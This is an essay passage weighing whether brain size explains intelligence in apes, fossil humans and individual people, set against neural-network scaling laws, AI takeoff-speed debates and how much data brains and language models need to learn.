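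Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite the scaling laws of neural networks, and note that some models succeed at certain tasks only once they have billions of parameters. The parallel is loose because the ABAB argument concerns how much a learner can consider at once. In a language model, that depends mostly on how much text it can take in, not on how many parameters it has. The biology is also uncertain. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the extra capacity partly to more densely packed neurons, whereas Herculano-Houzel's counts suggest that larger primate brains have more neurons at about the same density.

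### Grammar and the bonobo

Researchers have taught several apes to use symbols, and the results are the best evidence for an adaptation specific to language. Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who learned signs, used only five different words in his longest recorded utterance, a repetitive sixteen-word request to eat an orange. By contrast, two-year-old children combine nouns, verbs and prepositions in the right order.

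In one project, a child and a bonobo grew up with similar experience of language. From the age of three months, both heard spoken English and used a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing at about the age of two, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 to 3.19 meaningful units, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood far more than he produced. He could distinguish a request to put water in the coke from one to put coke in the water, but he had trouble when asked to give someone both the peas and the sweet potatoes.

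Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that the bonobo was limited by memory rather than grammar, because he could use word order but struggled with long lists. A supporter of the domain-specific account could reply that joining two nouns into one phrase itself requires grammar. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving apes sentences that demand equal memory but different amounts of grammar. Whichever explanation is right, training alone did not give the bonobo human-level language, so the ape brain must differ from the human one in some way that matters for language.

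### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether humans have a general advantage or a social one. They gave sixteen tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. Ten tasks concerned space, quantity and causality. The other six concerned communication, learning from others and understanding what others see or intend. The table gives the results overall and for some of the individual tasks.

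| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward when its container moves | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using a noise to find a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
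| Gesturing to obtain a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special social skills, which appear early and let children absorb the knowledge of their group. What children learn this way would explain their later superiority in everything else. The team argues that a general advantage should have put the children as far ahead on the physical tasks as on the social ones. Because the children did better on the physical tasks that involved hidden causes, the team also considers the possibility that humans are specially good at reasoning about things they cannot see, including other people's thoughts.

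In defense of the capacity account, Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that learning from a demonstration takes more capacity than learning alone, because the learner cannot control the pace. They also think children's capacity exceeds apes' only from about age three, which would explain why two-and-a-half-year-olds and apes score equally on physical tasks. But if toddlers have no more capacity than apes, it is hard to see why 86% of their attempts succeeded after a demonstration, compared with 10% for chimpanzees.

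The equal physical scores are weaker evidence than they seem. An animal can succeed on most of those tasks by guessing, which hides part of any difference in ability. With two choices, an animal that knows the answer on 36% of trials and guesses on the rest will score 68% on average. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons scored much like apes on the same tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Tasks that hardly separate monkeys from chimpanzees could easily miss a general difference between chimpanzees and toddlers.

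The large social gap is harder to dismiss. Dealing with human experimenters may have put the apes at a disadvantage, although they were bolder than the children with new people and objects. Herrmann and colleagues add that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, presumably because people bred them to live with humans. If so, selection can improve social skills without a large brain.

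Even an early social advantage may come partly from experience. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses Kliesch's hypothesis that human babies learn to learn from people because they are slow to start moving on their own. A young chimpanzee can explore alone, but a human baby has to stay where it is and watch its caregivers. The advantage would then come from slow motor development, not a larger brain or an inborn understanding of minds.

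### Culture as training data

Michael Tomasello, who worked on the toddler study, takes the cultural view that human thought is different because people can learn through others and work with them, not because they have greater individual brainpower (Tomasello, 2007). Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, call a population that shares knowledge a "collective brain". They think human brains gained about 56 billion neurons over two million years mainly because larger brains could store and pass on more of what others knew.

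In one set of laboratory experiments, people learned a skill, such as tying climbing knots or copying a picture with editing software, and then taught the next group. Some learners had access to more teachers than others, but their brains did not differ in any relevant way. By the final group, the worst performer among those with more teachers was better than the best performer among those with fewer.

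Outside the laboratory, counting shows that a brain large enough to learn arithmetic does not develop it on its own. Some languages have words only for one, two, three and many. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, exact number concepts depend on having number words, so they are unique to humans but not universal among them.

Cannell makes the same argument, counting the compressed experience of earlier generations as part of each person's training data. In the Hoffmann formula, extra parameters do not remove the penalty for limited data. By analogy, a larger brain would help most in an animal that also had more to learn from. Laland and Seed report that apes reared by humans do better on tests than other apes but remain far behind people, as one would expect if they had received better data without a larger brain.

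Culture mostly improves the content of what a child takes in, by supplying useful words, tools and explanations. The child does not take in more light and sound per hour than a young chimpanzee. The Hoffmann formula counts tokens of one kind of text, so it can't measure this improvement in content, which weakens the analogy.

Culture also cannot explain how it began. MacLean (2016) distinguishes how accumulated culture changed human thinking from how humans became so cultural in the first place. Laland and Seed explain the second with a feedback loop much like Cannell's, in which better learning from others also brought the richer food that large brains need. They think no single trait sets humans apart, because each ability strengthened the others.

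Orangutans provide a small test of this idea. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. All the animals lived in similar zoo conditions, yet the Sumatran ones were better at solving problems. This suggests chances to learn socially can favour better learning in general, although two species are too few to rule out other causes.

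The timing of human achievements is stronger evidence that brain size is only part of the change. Henrich and Muthukrishna estimate that human brains stopped getting bigger roughly 200,000 years ago or earlier, long before farming, writing or science. In *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, Bentz and Dutkiewicz (2026) analysed rows of marks on 260 objects from caves in south-western Germany. The marks were statistically indistinguishable from the earliest forerunner of writing in Mesopotamia, made about 35,000 years later. Their complexity stayed about the same for 10,000 years, whereas the Mesopotamian signs became much more complex within a few centuries, a difference in pace that no change in brain size could explain.

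### Fossil relatives

Extinct humans had brains of very different sizes, and some lived at the same time as our own species. Researchers disagree about what these extinct humans could do.

| Species | Brain volume | Age of the fossils | Disputed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* today | about 1,350 ml on average | – | – |
| Neanderthals | about 1,200 to 1,700 ml | until about 40,000 years ago | cave art, burial, counting marks |
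| *Homo naledi* | about 460 to 610 ml | about 335,000 to 236,000 years ago | burial, engraving |
| *Homo floresiensis* | about 420 ml (one skull) | about 100,000 to 60,000 years ago | use of fire, hunting large animals |

If brain size were enough, Neanderthals should have been about as intelligent as we are. They made glue from birch bark, hunted large animals and built rings of broken stalagmites deep in a French cave. In 2018 a team dated paintings in three Spanish caves to more than 64,000 years ago, before modern humans are known to have reached the area, but critics question the dates. Bentz and Dutkiewicz mention Neanderthal-era bones with regular cuts that may record numbers. Marked objects became much more common after modern humans arrived.

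That change doesn't necessarily mean Neanderthals were less intelligent. They lived in small, scattered groups, so according to the cultural account they would have invented less and lost more of their inventions even with identical minds. Others think their brains worked differently. In 2013 Eiluned Pearce, Chris Stringer and Robin Dunbar argued that Neanderthals' larger eyes and bodies left less of the brain for other purposes. In 2018 Simon Neubauer and colleagues found that our species' brains had reached modern size by 300,000 years ago but took on their rounder modern shape only later. Changes in how the brain was organised could have mattered even after its size stopped increasing.

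The small-brained species pose the opposite problem. *Homo floresiensis* had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, yet archaeologists found stone tools with its remains. Simple tools alone are weak evidence of humanlike intelligence, because the bonobo Kanzi also learned to strike sharp flakes from stones. Early reports also described the species using fire and hunting dwarf elephants, but later work linked the evidence of fire in the cave to modern humans.

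In 2023 Lee Berger's team announced that *Homo naledi* had buried its dead and engraved the walls of a South African cave. Reviewers found the evidence inadequate, and the dispute continues despite further work by the team. If the burials are real, they would be a more serious challenge to the sufficiency claim, because a brain well under half the size of ours supported behaviour that no living ape except humans shows. Ralph Holloway and colleagues reported in 2018 that the folds of the species' frontal lobe looked more human than ape-like, so the organisation of its brain would be a natural explanation for the behaviour.

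### Genes that enlarge the cortex

Genetic experiments provide the most direct evidence that growth itself can matter, because they are closer to controlled experiments on brain size than any comparison between species. The number of neurons in the cortex depends on how many precursor cells an embryo has and how long they keep dividing. *ARHGAP11B*, a gene that arose after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, increases the number of these cells. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues found that it made the normally smooth cortex of some mouse embryos fold. In 2020 a related team put it into marmoset monkeys, whose fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex. In 2021 Lei Xing and colleagues reported that adult mice with the gene also had a larger cortex and more flexible memory.

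Another group of human genes, *NOTCH2NL*, keeps precursor cells dividing for longer. These genes fit the capacity account well because they show how a few simple mutations could add neurons across the cortex. Neanderthals also had *ARHGAP11B*, so it cannot explain any difference between them and us. *TKTL1* might explain such a difference. Its usual modern form differs from the Neanderthal form by one amino acid and produced more precursor cells in a 2022 experiment, but critics have pointed out that some living people carry the Neanderthal form.

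Other genetic changes affected more than the number of neurons. *SRGAP2C* slows the maturing of synapses and increases how many each neuron has. Laland and Seed note that synapse genes in the front of the human cortex are most active about five years after birth, compared with a few months in chimpanzees, which would give children longer to learn. *FOXP2*, a gene linked to a particular ability, doesn't clearly support either side. Damage to it impairs speech, but songbirds have a version too, and Neanderthals shared the human one. As the brain grew, its connections and the timing of its development also changed, so genetics does not support size as the only difference.

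### What a threefold increase would buy

The exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured gives a rough idea of what size alone might do. If a human brain has three times as many units as a chimpanzee's, and loss is proportional to N^−0.076, then

3^−0.076 ≈ 0.92

so the human brain's loss would be about 8% lower. With the exponent of 0.34 from the Hoffmann formula, the part of the loss that comes from limited size would fall by 31%, while the other parts would stay the same.

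The 8% and 31% figures don't measure how much more intelligent humans are than chimpanzees. Nobody has measured an ape's loss, neurons are not parameters, and both exponents come from models trained on text. A small fall in average loss can also bring a large gain on difficult tasks, as it did for Chinchilla.

A rhesus macaque has about 1.7 billion cortical neurons, a chimpanzee 7.4 billion and a human 16 billion. By Kaplan's exponent, loss would fall by about 11% from macaque to chimpanzee but by only about 6% from chimpanzee to human. To explain why only humans build cities, a supporter of scaling has to add something to the smooth power law, such as a threshold in memory or the accumulation of culture.

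### The ape-human gap in AI forecasts

Because of the gap between apes and humans, some forecasters think AI might go from well below human ability to well above it with little warning. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises their reasoning. Our ancestors were once no more capable than chimpanzees, but in a short time by evolutionary standards, humans developed language and science and came to dominate the world. If a modest change in brains had such large effects, a modest improvement in AI might have similarly large effects.

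In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses human evolution as one of several clues to how much ability a mind gains from more investment in thinking. He proposes that each side in the debate write down the curve of returns it expects, so that historical evidence could rule out some of the curves.

Whether the human change looks sudden depends on the timescale. Peñaherrera-Aguirre (2023) estimated general intelligence across living and extinct primates and found that it rose in bursts, with the largest after the human line split from the gorilla line about ten million years ago. Nobody can test extinct primates, so these estimates depend heavily on the model used to make them. Even if they are right, a burst that lasted millions of years is weak evidence about whether AI will improve over months or decades.

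Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees mainly for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could have gone unused for a long time. Once such abilities began to affect survival, evolution improved them quickly. AI developers, by contrast, have tried to build useful systems from the start. They should find the simple improvements early, when each brings only a modest gain, so progress should be more continuous.

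The reply leaves a puzzle, since chimpanzees would surely benefit from better tools and better social learning. One answer is that being unusually good at learning from others helps little when the others know little, so selection for it would become strong only after a group had accumulated some knowledge. Developers of language models do not face this obstacle, because they begin with a vast written record.

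For that reason, other writers doubt that AI could repeat the human jump. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) describes the arrival of symbolic language and cumulative technology as a change from zero to one, which can happen only once. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope) also argues that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden leap in AI. Their case is strongest if culture produced most of the gap between humans and other apes. If a threshold in capacity produced it instead, larger AI systems might cross further thresholds, and we couldn't tell where those are from human evolution or from a smooth curve of falling loss.

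## Brain size and intelligence among people

Comparing people avoids many of the problems of comparing species, because people can take the same tests and follow the same instructions. Since about 1990, researchers have been able to measure living brains with MRI scanners. People with larger brains score higher on average, but the relationship is weak, so most of the variation in scores must have other causes.

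### How strong the correlation is

The correlation between brain volume and test scores can range from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (the two rise together along a straight line). The first MRI study, published in 1991, reported a correlation of 0.51 in a small group of students. Larger studies have found much weaker correlations. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found an average of 0.24 among healthy participants. Repeating the calculation under 432 combinations of reasonable choices about which data to include and how to average them gave results from 0.10 to 0.37, mostly in the 0.20s.

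The team thinks even 0.24 is probably too high, since researchers have tended to publish strong correlations and leave out weak ones. Poor tests, however, lower the measured correlation. In the same data, it was 0.31 for the best intelligence tests and 0.19 for merely good ones.

In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019) fixed their methods in advance to avoid selective reporting. They studied 13,608 adults from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and test scores after adjusting for sex, age, height and ancestry. Their main test was crude, with thirteen questions and a two-minute limit. Correcting for its unreliability raised the correlation to about 0.25. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) used four tests to estimate g, the general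 factor of intelligence, and found a correlation of 0.276 with brain size.

With a correlation of 0.2, brain size accounts for 4% of the variation in scores, since 0.2² = 0.04. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 15. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average should therefore score about 0.2 × 15 = 3 points above average.

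| Estimate | Correlation | Variation explained | IQ points per standard deviation of brain volume | Chance that the larger-brained of two people scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest in the meta-analysis | 0.10 | 1% | 1.5 | 53% |
| UK Biobank, one short test | 0.19 | 4% | 2.9 | 56% |
| Meta-analysis, healthy people | 0.24 | 6% | 3.6 | 58% |
| UK Biobank, four tests | 0.28 | 8% | 4.1 | 59% |
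| Highest in the meta-analysis | 0.37 | 14% | 5.6 | 62% |

The last column assumes that both brain volume and scores follow a bell curve. Even at the highest estimate, brain size is a poor guide to which of two people is more intelligent. A correlation of 0.2 implies that if everyone's brain were the same size, the standard deviation of IQ would shrink only from 15 points to 14.7.

In the analysis by Nave and colleagues, brain volume explained 2.1% of the variation in test performance beyond what sex, height and the other control variables explained. An extra 100 cm³ of brain volume was associated with about 2 more IQ points and 0.4 more years of schooling. Philipp Koellinger, one of the team, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Bigger Brains Linked With Slightly Better Cognitive Performance* that other factors must account for 98% of the variation.

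### Whether larger brains cause higher scores

A correlation this small could come from something that affects both brain size and test scores, such as childhood nutrition or wealth. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, because they usually grow up in the same home. It also deals with correlations caused by who marries whom. If people with high test scores tend to marry people with large heads, their children will inherit both traits, and the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other. But chance determines which copy of each gene a child gets from a parent, so this would not give the larger-brained sibling an advantage in test scores.

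In *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) found that siblings with larger brains tended to score higher. Earlier sibling studies had found no such tendency, but each had fewer than 100 participants. The correlation within families was 0.18 among 1,022 people with brain scans, and 0.19 among 2,698 people for whom they used head circumference instead. Both figures are corrected for measurement error, as is the 0.25 from UK Biobank, so they can be compared with it. Differences between families may account for part of the correlation in the general population, but probably not most of it.

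Siblings can still differ in health and experience, so researchers have also looked for genetic evidence of causation. If brain size affects intelligence, any genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise intelligence. But a variant that raises intelligence need not enlarge the brain, because it could work in some other way, for example by improving synapses. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, found this pattern. All 24 variants most clearly linked to brain volume shifted intelligence in the same direction as brain volume. Of the 243 variants most clearly linked to intelligence, only 151 (62%) shifted both in the same direction, compared with about half expected by chance.

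Lee and Morris (2025) conclude from the sibling and genetic evidence that the link is probably causal, but note that the pattern weakened when larger studies added more variants. Total volume may only stand in for the real cause, which could be the number of neurons in certain regions. Genetic studies also disagree about the direction. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* linked larger brains to higher ability, but its tests of direction suggested that ability affects brain structure. Nave and colleagues also allow for this, since brains adapt to how people use them. The sibling results make a causal effect of size likely, though small.

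Extending that effect to apes gives a rough estimate of how much size alone could explain. A sibling correlation of 0.18 corresponds to about 2.7 IQ points per standard deviation of brain volume, and one standard deviation is about 111 cm³ in the UK Biobank scans. Shrinking an average human brain to a third of its volume, roughly the size of a chimpanzee's, would reduce it by about seven standard deviations and lower IQ by about 19 points. If IQ depends on percentage changes in volume rather than absolute ones, the loss would be about 33 points. People who score 33 points below average still talk, count and learn from others far better than any chimpanzee. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, and it would miss any threshold below the human range. But it does not support the idea that the ape-human gap is just a larger version of the effect of brain size among people.

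### Men and women

Men's brains are on average about 1.4 standard deviations larger than women's. If brain size predicted intelligence between the sexes as it does within each sex, a correlation of 0.24 would put men about 5 IQ points ahead on average. But Cox and colleagues report little or no difference in average intelligence.

Comparing neuron counts instead of brain volume may not remove the discrepancy. *Neocortical neuron number in humans* (Pakkenberg and Gundersen, 1997) estimated that women average 19 billion neurons in the neocortex and men 23 billion, and *Neocortical glial cell numbers in human brains* (2008) also found 19% more neurons in men. Both estimates come from the older method of counting cells in thin slices, so the difference in neurons is less certain than the difference in volume.

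A correlation within a group describes how people vary around that group's average. It doesn't explain why two groups have different averages. Scores can rise with brain volume at the same rate in women and men but follow two separate lines, with women scoring higher than men at any given volume. Rodents and primates likewise follow separate lines for brain mass and neuron number. Men's extra brain volume may mostly go with a larger body, or other features of women's brains may make up for their smaller size. Nave and colleagues mention that women have a thicker cortex, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that several aspects of structure and connectivity compensate.

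The slopes for the two sexes seem similar. Nave and colleagues found correlations of 0.16 in women and 0.15 in men, and Cox and colleagues found no significant difference. But *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* found a clearer relationship in women.

Nave and colleagues adjusted for ancestry because populations can differ slightly in height and brain size and also in schools and health care. If the group with larger brains also had better schools, the schools could raise its scores and make brain size look responsible. The same problem can arise when comparing any two groups.

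### Why abilities seem to vary more than brains do

The average brain volume in the UK Biobank scans was about 1,168 cm³, so a standard deviation is 9.5% of the average. Someone three standard deviations above average has only about 1.8 times as much brain as someone three below. In the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to language models, loss is proportional to N^−0.076. If a brain that is one standard deviation larger has 10% more units, then

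1.1^−0.076 ≈ 0.993

so its loss would be only about 0.7% lower. Even the 1.8-fold difference would lower loss by just 4%. Yet some people make discoveries in mathematics while others struggle with simple reasoning problems.

The weak correlation removes part of this puzzle. Brain size explains only a few percent of the variation in scores, so a law about size doesn't have to explain the rest. Something else must explain it, which is awkward for anyone who, like Branwen, equates g with the brain's total resources. There are four possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

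### Many tasks may lie close together

A small fall in loss may let a system solve many new tasks. The patterns a good learner has yet to find are subtle, and each might help with many problems. If the number of solvable tasks grows quickly enough as loss approaches its floor, doubling the units could double the number of tasks a system can solve, even though loss falls by only 5%. Chinchilla's large gain on MMLU from a small fall in loss shows that this kind of amplification can happen.

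But amplification can't make brain size the main cause of human differences in ability. If a person's loss depended only on brain size, the person with the larger brain would always be able to do more, however many tasks each small improvement unlocked. Ranking people by brain size would then also rank them by ability, apart from measurement error. On most estimates, though, the larger-brained of two people scores higher less than 60% of the time. Some other difference between people must be the main cause, though amplification could increase its effects too.

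### Human differences may look large only from close up

Intelligence tests exaggerate differences between people by design. Test designers leave out tasks that nearly everyone can do, such as recognising a cup or following a conversation, and tasks that nobody can do. They also set the standard deviation at 15 points, however large the underlying differences are. An IQ of 130 therefore shows that someone outscored about 98% of people, but not how large the underlying difference is.

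Genetic and imaging studies can't show how wide the human range is, because most of them rely on the same kind of scores. Tests with natural units are more informative. In one test that Cox and colleagues used, people had a minute to match symbols to numbers. They averaged 19 correct matches, with a standard deviation of 5.2, so someone one standard deviation above average made 28% more. Participants were 44 to 81 years old, so some of this spread must come from ageing. Even so, 28% is much larger than 0.7%, although matching speed is not the same measure as loss and another task would give a different percentage.

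The view that people differ only slightly in intelligence also makes discovery hard to explain. A small lead might be enough to solve a problem that no one else could, but then the lead matters a great deal in practice, even if it is small compared with the gap between people and mice.

### Harmful mutations may add noise

Everyone inherits many slightly harmful mutations. Perhaps brain size sets an upper limit on a person's intelligence, and these mutations keep each person below that limit by a different amount. The Master Synthesis contains a similar idea. If this idea is right, Cannell's figure for the human brain describes what a hypothetical person without such mutations could do.

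These mutations might work by making signals between neurons less reliable. Recognising an object takes a single quick pass through the visual system, so a little noise in the signals would do little harm. A logic puzzle takes many steps, so small mistakes would compound, as they do when language models attempt long tasks. Noise should also slow reactions, because a brain with unreliable signals has to collect evidence for longer before deciding.

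Genetic studies support part of this account. They have linked intelligence to a very large number of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, and many small effects added together produce a bell curve. In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*, Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) report that scores combining these variants predict up to 11% of the variation in cognitive abilities, more than most estimates for brain volume. According to Lee and Morris, the variants with the clearest effects tend to act on the development of neurons and on synapses. Many of them don't enlarge the brain, so they must often affect intelligence in some other way.

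None of this evidence points specifically to harmful mutations. Lee and Morris note that most human traits show the same pattern of many tiny effects. These studies also deal mainly with common variants, while natural selection tends to keep seriously harmful ones rare.

The evidence on reaction time is also mixed. Nave and colleagues found that people with higher general ability reacted somewhat faster, as the noise account predicts, but part of that link is automatic because reaction time was one of the four tests they used to calculate general ability. They found no significant relationship between reaction time and brain volume, which makes sense if noise and size are separate influences. But poorly insulated nerve fibres could also slow reactions without making signals noisier.

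### Brains may differ in their wiring

People with equally large brains might also have better or worse connections. In a scaling law, a better design could change the exponent or the constant multiplier, so two brains with the same number of neurons could have very different losses. Savants, who have an extraordinary memory or gift for calculation and are often autistic, suggest that organisation can greatly change what a brain is good at. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape hardly affected its loss, but they compared versions of a single successful design.

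Brain scans have so far found only weak signs of such differences. *Structural architecture and brain network efficiency link polygenic scores to intelligence* looked for brain features that link genetic variants to intelligence. In its combined analysis of structure and connectivity, most of the features that stood out were the surface areas of particular parts of the cortex, though the sample was small for so many measures. Cox and colleagues found correlations of less than 0.1 between intelligence and the fine structure of white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring. Their whole-brain measures of grey and white matter together explained 5.4% of the variation in g among middle-aged participants and 13.6% among older ones.

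Location within the brain may matter more. Cox and colleagues found stronger correlations with intelligence for parts of the frontal lobe than for the parietal lobe, which is mildly surprising under P-FIT, the theory that Branwen used. The thalamus, a small structure deep in the brain that relays signals to the cortex, had a correlation of 0.25, nearly as high as the whole brain's. In *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025) found the strongest relationship in an upper, outer part of the frontal lobe, and genetic evidence that a larger surface area there raises intelligence.

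MRI can't rule out important differences at a finer scale. These scans divide the brain into cubes about a millimetre wide, and one cube of cortex holds more than ten thousand neurons. Counting neurons might be a better test than measuring volume, but the usual methods require a brain from someone who has died. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, nobody seems to have checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons.

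The wiring account is compatible with a bell curve of scores. If thousands of genetic variants each adjust the brain's connections slightly, scores would vary as smoothly as height does. Scores would form clusters if a few genes each made a large change. With many small variants, the wiring and mutation accounts overlap, because a mutation could add noise by disturbing how neurons connect. Variants that act on synapses fit either account, and current scans are too coarse to distinguish the two.

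## How much brains and networks need to learn from

Developers choose how much data to train a network on as well as how large to make it, and people and networks learn from very different amounts of data. The human brain has hundreds of times as many synapses as GPT-3 had parameters, yet children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that GPT-3 needed. Compute-optimal training uses about twenty tokens per parameter. At that rate, a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would need more words than a child would normally hear in a hundred million years.

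### The brain as a compute-optimal network

The usual figure for the human brain is about 10^14 synapses. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the rule gives

20 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^15 tokens

which is about 1,400 times as many as Chinchilla trained on. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen calls the synapse figure extremely loose. Counting only the cortex, with 16 billion neurons and 1,000 synapses each, gives 1.6 × 10^13. High estimates for the whole brain reach 10^15. The network would therefore need somewhere between 3 × 10^14 and 2 × 10^16 tokens.

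A synapse may also store less than a parameter. Gros (2025) notes in *From generative AI to the brain* that synapses seem to have a limited number of possible strengths, though researchers dispute how many. A synapse with ten possible strengths would store just over three bits, whereas developers have traditionally used 32 bits for each parameter. This difference may not matter much, because networks still work when developers round each parameter to one of sixteen values.

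The amount of data a person gets is even less certain. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the latest round of a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. The main limits are 10 million and 100 million words. Children hear perhaps a few million words a year, so they wouldn't reach 100 million until at least their teens. The table compares this and other counts with the 2 × 10^15 tokens that the rule requires.

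| What counts as one token | Number in a life | Compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A word, at the upper BabyLM limit | 10^8 | 20 million times too few |
| A word, with speech in every waking minute for 20 years | 10^9 | 2 million times too few |
| A second, over 80 years | 2.5 × 10^9 | 800,000 times too few |
| A word, with non-stop reading for 80 years | 10^10 | 200,000 times too few |
| A hundredth of a second, over 30 years | 10^11 | 20,000 times too few |
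| A bit from the senses, at 10 million a second for 80 years | 2.5 × 10^16 | 12 times more than enough |

Comparing the whole brain with words alone is a little unfair, since most of the brain handles things other than language. If language areas make up about 6% of the cortex, they have roughly 10^12 synapses by the low estimate, and would still need 200,000 times as many words as the upper BabyLM limit.

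We can't use a scaling law to decide which row of the table is right. If Hoffmann and colleagues had counted data in blocks of 1,000 tokens, their rule would have been one block for every fifty parameters, and Chinchilla would have been the same model. Nobody has established a natural unit of data for the brain, so changing the unit can turn a huge shortage of data into a surplus.

### Whether the brain is too large for its data

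Cannell concluded from the Chinchilla results that the human brain is already too large for the data a person gets in a lifetime. He used this to argue that people with still larger brains would not be much more intelligent. As further evidence, he pointed to whales and elephants, which have plenty of room for larger brains but have neuron and synapse counts within about a factor of ten of those in humans.

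The Hoffmann formula shows what his conclusion would mean. With 10^14 parameters and 10^8 tokens, limited size adds about 0.007 to the loss and limited data adds about 2.4. Doubling the data would lower the loss by 0.4, while shrinking the brain to a third of its size would raise the loss by only 0.003, less than a tenth of one percent. Taken literally, the formula implies that humans gained almost nothing from having brains three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Anyone who uses it to show that the human brain is too large for its data cannot also claim that size is the main reason humans are more intelligent than apes, unless culture first gave humans much more to learn from.

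Some evidence suggests that the brain has more connections than it needs. Branwen points out that children can lose a large part of the brain, even a whole hemisphere, and recover surprisingly well if the loss comes early enough. The weak correlation between brain size and test scores also suggests this.

But a compute-optimal network is best only for a developer who wants to save compute. Doubling a network's size takes as much compute as doubling its data, so the rule treats the two as equivalent. For an animal, a larger brain and a longer childhood reduce the chances of reproducing by different amounts. A larger brain needs more food, while a childhood twice as long gives the animal twice as long to die before it reproduces. If the longer childhood did more harm, natural selection would have favoured a brain much larger than the rule predicts.

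Developers also abandon the rule when their costs change, and some train models on as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter if they expect to run them often. When text is scarce, the best network is larger than the rule suggests. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* that, in most practical situations, the classic split between size and data is not the best one.

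Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied an extreme case, with only 200 million tokens of text and no limit on compute. With the usual training settings, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because it fitted accidental details of the training text. The team then made weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, about thirty times as strong as usual. The loss now fell steadily with size, up to networks 140 times as large as the Chinchilla rule recommends:

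L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. Size therefore helps even when data are scarce, but not for long. At 1.4 billion parameters the loss is already within 0.04 of the floor, and growing the network to the size of a brain would gain almost nothing more. Cannell seems to be right that extra size eventually stops helping when data are fixed. How soon it stops depends on the training method, though, and nobody knows the brain's method well enough to say whether it has reached that point.

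There is also no strong reason to expect the same numbers in brains. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted how fast loss falls with data from two measured properties of the text: how quickly the connection between two tokens fades with distance, and how much easier the next token is to predict with more of the preceding text. If scaling exponents depend on such properties, learning from a child's stream of sights, sounds and speech should produce different exponents. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), the best size for a network may depend on the quality and order of its training data.

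Cannell has made similar points himself. He once warned against inferring much from the Chinchilla results, because people learn from better material in a better order. His 2022 table, which measures everything in bits, also implies that the human brain is not too large for its data. In that table, a person's lifetime data are ten times the brain's storage capacity, whereas Chinchilla's data are only five times the model's capacity.

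### Why people need less data

People learn language from far less text than language models do. Chinchilla trained on about 14,000 times as many tokens as the upper BabyLM limit. Part of the difference may be that people also get a lot of data from sight, hearing and touch, which a word count leaves out. Someone who saw an entirely new image every waking second for twenty years, with each image worth 1,000 tokens, would take in about 4 × 10^11 tokens, nearly a third of Chinchilla's training data.

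Branwen rejects the explanation based on the amount of sensory input because most of that input is predictable, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen. Better evidence comes from blind and deaf people, who miss a large share of this input yet often have a normal ability to solve unfamiliar problems. According to Branwen, training networks on images or on robots' movements has also done little to change the exponents of their scaling laws. Sensory experience may well help people understand what words refer to, but the number of bits doesn't seem to be what matters.

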